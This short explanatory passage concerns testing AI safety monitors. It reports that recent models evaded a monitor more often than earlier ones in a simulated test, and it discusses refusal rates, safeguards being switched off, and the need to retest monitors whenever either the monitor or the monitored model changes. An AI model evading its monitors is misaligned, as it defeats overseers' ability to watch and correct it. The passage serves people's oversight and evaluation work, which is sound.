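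In one simulated test, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones did. The published rate excludes runs in which a model refused to make an attempt. This rate shows how well the monitor works, but an overseer also needs the refusal rate to know how often the monitor is needed. The test ran the models with their safeguards switched off, so neither rate would apply directly to a product in use.

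AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a monitor's test results apply to the model it was tested on, and developers release new models every few months. A port has to retest a portal when the portal's software changes, but the materials that smugglers might carry stay much the same. The owner of an AI monitor has to retest it whenever either the monitor or the monitored model changes.
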